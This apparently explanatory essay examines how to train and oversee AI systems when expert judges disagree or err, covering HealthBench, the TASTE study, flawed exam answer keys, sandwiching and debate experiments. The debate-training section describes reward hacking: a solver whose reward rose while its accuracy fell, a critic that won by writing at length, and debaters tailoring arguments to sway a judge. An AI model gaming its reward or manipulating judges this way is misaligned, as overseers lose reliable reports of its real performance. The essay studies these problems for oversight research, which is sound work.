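$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here is what that gives if the doctors are right 85% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers | Agreement with the doctors' marks |
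|---|---|---|
| As skilled as the doctors, with its own mistakes | 85% | 74.5% |
| More skilled, with its own mistakes | 95% | 81.5% |
| Copies the doctors, mistakes included | 85% | 100% |

A higher score reflects greater skill only up to a point. Beyond that, a model can raise its score only by learning the doctors' mistakes, and training it with a reward built from their marks would push it to do so. A developer who has only the marks can't tell where that point is.

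The same limit applies to AI graders. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether answers meet its criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared GPT-4.1's decisions with 6,200 of the physicians' marks and found a macro-F1 of 0.707, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported. OpenAI considers this about as good as the agreement between two physicians, which is a reasonable case for letting the model stand in for one. But the comparison couldn't show that the model grades better than a physician, because it counts GPT-4.1 as wrong whenever the model is right and the physician is wrong.

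### Experts grading AI safety research

AI companies increasingly want AI systems to do safety research, and a developer who trains them for it needs someone to judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much experienced researchers agree in these judgements. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

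Before the discussions, researchers who preferred one of two proposals agreed with a colleague's preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that researchers held with "strong" confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two in the other conversation, so a researcher who gave in to a partner didn't raise the figure.

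Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which went from 53% before to 49% after across all levels of confidence. Among the strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that researchers who remain very sure after discussion are worth listening to than that discussion makes researchers agree.

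To build their test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, limiting how often any one proposal appeared. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. If all researchers are equally likely to side with the general opinion, the formula used earlier for the Swiss physicians gives a probability of about 87% that each one does. Because each label comes from a single person, even a perfect judge of what researchers in general prefer would then disagree with about one label in eight.

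If the researchers shared the work evenly, each scored about 54 proposals, which makes about 1,400 possible pairs per person and 14,000 in all. Only 166 pairs met the conditions for confidence and score gap. The 77% therefore covers only about 1% of the possible pairs, where agreement was most likely, so the 53% is a better guide to the judgement of research in general.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Most others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

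A low score here needn't mean poor judgement. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the labels for the 18 pairs that answered the same question. That is well below chance, so the model must have followed some rule that the researchers rejected. Baig and colleagues found that the models favoured whichever proposal better answered the question, although the instructions told judges not to concentrate on that. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

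A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. That figure is correct, since the timetable allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might have removed some of the disagreement, though the doctors who vote on AI answers for a developer may well get less.

Agreement is somewhat higher on more familiar work. For GDPval, published in 2025, OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI systems' work with that of an experienced colleague, without knowing which was which. The tasks included legal briefs and nursing care plans. Two human graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with the human graders about 66%.

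### When the answer key is wrong

Giving every test question an official answer does not necessarily avoid the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, contains 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. The research organisation FutureHouse checked a sample of the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's makers commissioned their own review of these subjects and put the figure at about 18%.

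One disputed question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists expect it to be solid and fairly reactive, so one could reasonably argue that it is not a noble gas.

The exam's makers accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong, and that rule lets bad answer keys through. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions but never happen to give the wrong key's answer. The rule then removes four-fifths of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share becomes

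$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 21\%$$

Any developer who collects cases where a model and the experts disagree will collect the experts' mistakes too. HealthBench Professional also favoured cases that models did poorly on, so it needs repeated review by physicians more than an ordinary test would.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study the oversight of AI systems that know more than their users, before those systems outgrow the experts too. The name "sandwiching" comes from placing a model's ability between that of non-experts and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned the idea into an experimental procedure. Applied to medical advice, it would run like this:

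1. Researchers choose a model that knows more medicine than members of the public but whose answers doctors can still check.
2. Members of the public try to get good medical answers from the model, using some method of oversight and no help from doctors.
3. Doctors examine the result and compare it with what the model produces under their own careful supervision.
4. If it falls short, the members of the public change their method and try again.

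In the 2022 experiment, people answered difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had no time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI model. They did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same idea to people who want software but can't program. The measure of success is how close they come to the result an expert would get.

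Later results with stronger models are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave human judges various kinds of help in two studies. None of the assisted groups did better overall than people who consulted a strong model that was free to argue for the answer it favoured. When a model is usually right, a person who overrules it needs to recognise the cases where it is wrong.

Sandwiching assumes that the experts agree with one another and know more than the model. HealthBench's doctors disagreed on more than a fifth of their marks, so an oversight method could pass with one panel of doctors and fail with another. And once models outscore specialists, as in HealthBench Professional, there may be nobody left to carry out the third step. Researchers then have to hope that a method that worked for non-experts under doctors' supervision will also work for doctors without supervision.

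### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach, called debate, in 2018:

1. Two AI systems of equal ability take opposing positions on a question.
2. They argue in turns, each responding to what the other has written.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner.
4. In training, the winner receives the reward, so each system gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes.

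Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, a judge can recognise a flaw once the opponent points to it, even if the judge could never have found it alone. In an early test, the judge was a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59% of digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% when two debaters chose them, one of them arguing for a wrong digit.

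Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In many studies they assign that answer, so the system argues for the wrong one half the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, since real AI systems usually argue for answers they reached themselves.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests with human judges. They asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology, choosing participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

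The improvement is statistically significant, but it slightly overstates how much debate helped. The debate group started below chance, so even random guessing the second time would have moved it up towards 50%. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 judges, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than chance.

Combining the judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of several people who had read a debate and gave confident people more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after). One would expect this from Condorcet's theorem, since conversation can make people's mistakes less independent.

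Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, though with three judges this reversal could be due to chance.

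*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar weakness when small models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. Several copies of one AI grader can all agree and still provide little more evidence than one copy.

### What makes debate work

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy, in which a model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its own solution. The debates added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge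 checked its claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

A developer could copy this cheaply by showing doctors a written critique of each AI answer before they vote. But Elasky and colleagues needed the correct solutions to tell which critics were good enough. When no correct answer is known, nobody can check beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge.

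The weakest judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step and presented what they had agreed on. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and slightly lowered that of stronger ones. The risk is that two models with the same blind spot will agree on a mistake, and the judge will see no argument against it.

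These experiments leave the AI systems unchanged, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. A Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. In the debate version, the model also played a critic. For example, if six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

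Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its real accuracy fell. With one, accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on a weak judge's opinion and training on the truth.

The steadiness matters more than the two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and training should stop. The developer sees only the reward, which looked best while the model was getting worse. In early debate runs, though, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues noticed this because they could check the mathematics, and they had to limit its critiques to 150 words.

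They list value judgements among the tasks that need this kind of training but, like the other experimenters, tested it on questions with known answers. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whose judges were chosen for their opposing beliefs about COVID-19, used claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. Researchers have little choice, since they can't show that judges have improved without knowing the right verdicts. But they are then left to assume that their results carry over to contested questions.

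### Which disagreements a debate could settle

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions of AI safety proposals and had a language model sort the researchers' reasons for disagreeing. The share of reasons in each category gives a rough idea of how much a debate could help.

| Why the researchers disagreed | Share | Could a debate help? |
|---|---|---|
| One had misread the proposal | 17% | Yes, by pointing to the passage |
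| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes, by citing it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Partly |
| It was unclear how far a proposal answered the question | 5% | Partly |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | It could sharpen the arguments, but only an experiment would settle it |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Not where the difference is one of values |
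| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

A debate could clearly resolve about a quarter of these disagreements, and perhaps a third. The 21% isn't purely about values, since whether a project is feasible is partly a matter of fact. The shares also don't carry over directly to medicine, where doctors often disagree because the patient's message leaves something out. A debater could point out that nobody has asked whether the tightness comes on at rest, but the AI system has to ask the patient to get the answer.

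Suppose two AI systems debate the chest-pain answers in front of a doctor. One defends answer B, which advises seeing a doctor this week, and cites the study in which doctors who admitted more people with chest pain had no fewer deaths among their patients. The other defends answer A, which advises going to an emergency department today, and replies that those patients had already reached a hospital. The doctor now knows more than most of the ten who voted, but must still decide how many unnecessary trips are acceptable to find one patient in danger, and a cautious doctor will pick A.

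With debate, the developer therefore still has to choose whose judgement to learn from, but chooses a judge instead of voters. This choice may matter even more, because the debaters are rewarded in training for persuading a particular judge. They will learn to raise alarming possibilities if the judge is cautious and to dwell on wasted trips if the judge is relaxed. Arguments would be harder to tailor to a panel of judges with different habits, but the developer would again have to decide how to combine their verdicts.

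### Working without an answer key

A developer can look for cases that resolve later. Some patients come back with a diagnosis, and some research proposals become experiments with results. If the developer stores the experts' judgements beforehand, it can later check who judged well, but this requires many cases. Telling an expert who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes about 350 resolved cases per expert, assuming the usual statistical standards and a separate set of cases for each. The cases that resolve are also unusual, because people run the experiments that already look promising, and a patient who felt better may never report back.

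Developers can still check whether experts are consistent by showing them some pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, because this needs no right answers. If the experts often contradict themselves, the developer should improve the question before recruiting anyone else. In TASTE, the researchers scored every proposal twice, but with a discussion in between, so a score could have changed because the discussion persuaded the researcher or because the researcher was inconsistent.

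When experts continue to disagree, the developer can report the split. It could include the pairs that divided experts in its tests, not only those they were confident about, and publish how often experts chose each answer. An AI system could also report the split to its user, for instance by saying that most doctors would advise going to hospital today but a substantial minority would advise waiting for an appointment this week. That is more honest than a single recommendation, though some frightened people will want to be told what to do.

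Contested cases can also go to someone better placed to decide. Carro and colleagues' results suggest using judges' confidence to choose which cases to pass on. After reading a debate, human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. But only 27.6% of their judgements were that confident. The rest must have been right about 56% of the time, and passing them all on would mean referring nearly three-quarters of the cases.

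The system would also need somewhere to send disputed cases. In medicine, passing a case upwards works well when the next doctor can examine the patient or order a test, because that doctor will then have more information and not just a higher rank. For a research proposal, the equivalent is a small trial experiment. More information would not settle a disagreement over how much fear and expense a small danger justifies. Patients, or a body that answers to them, should decide that question, since a more senior cardiologist has no better claim to decide it than the ten doctors who voted.
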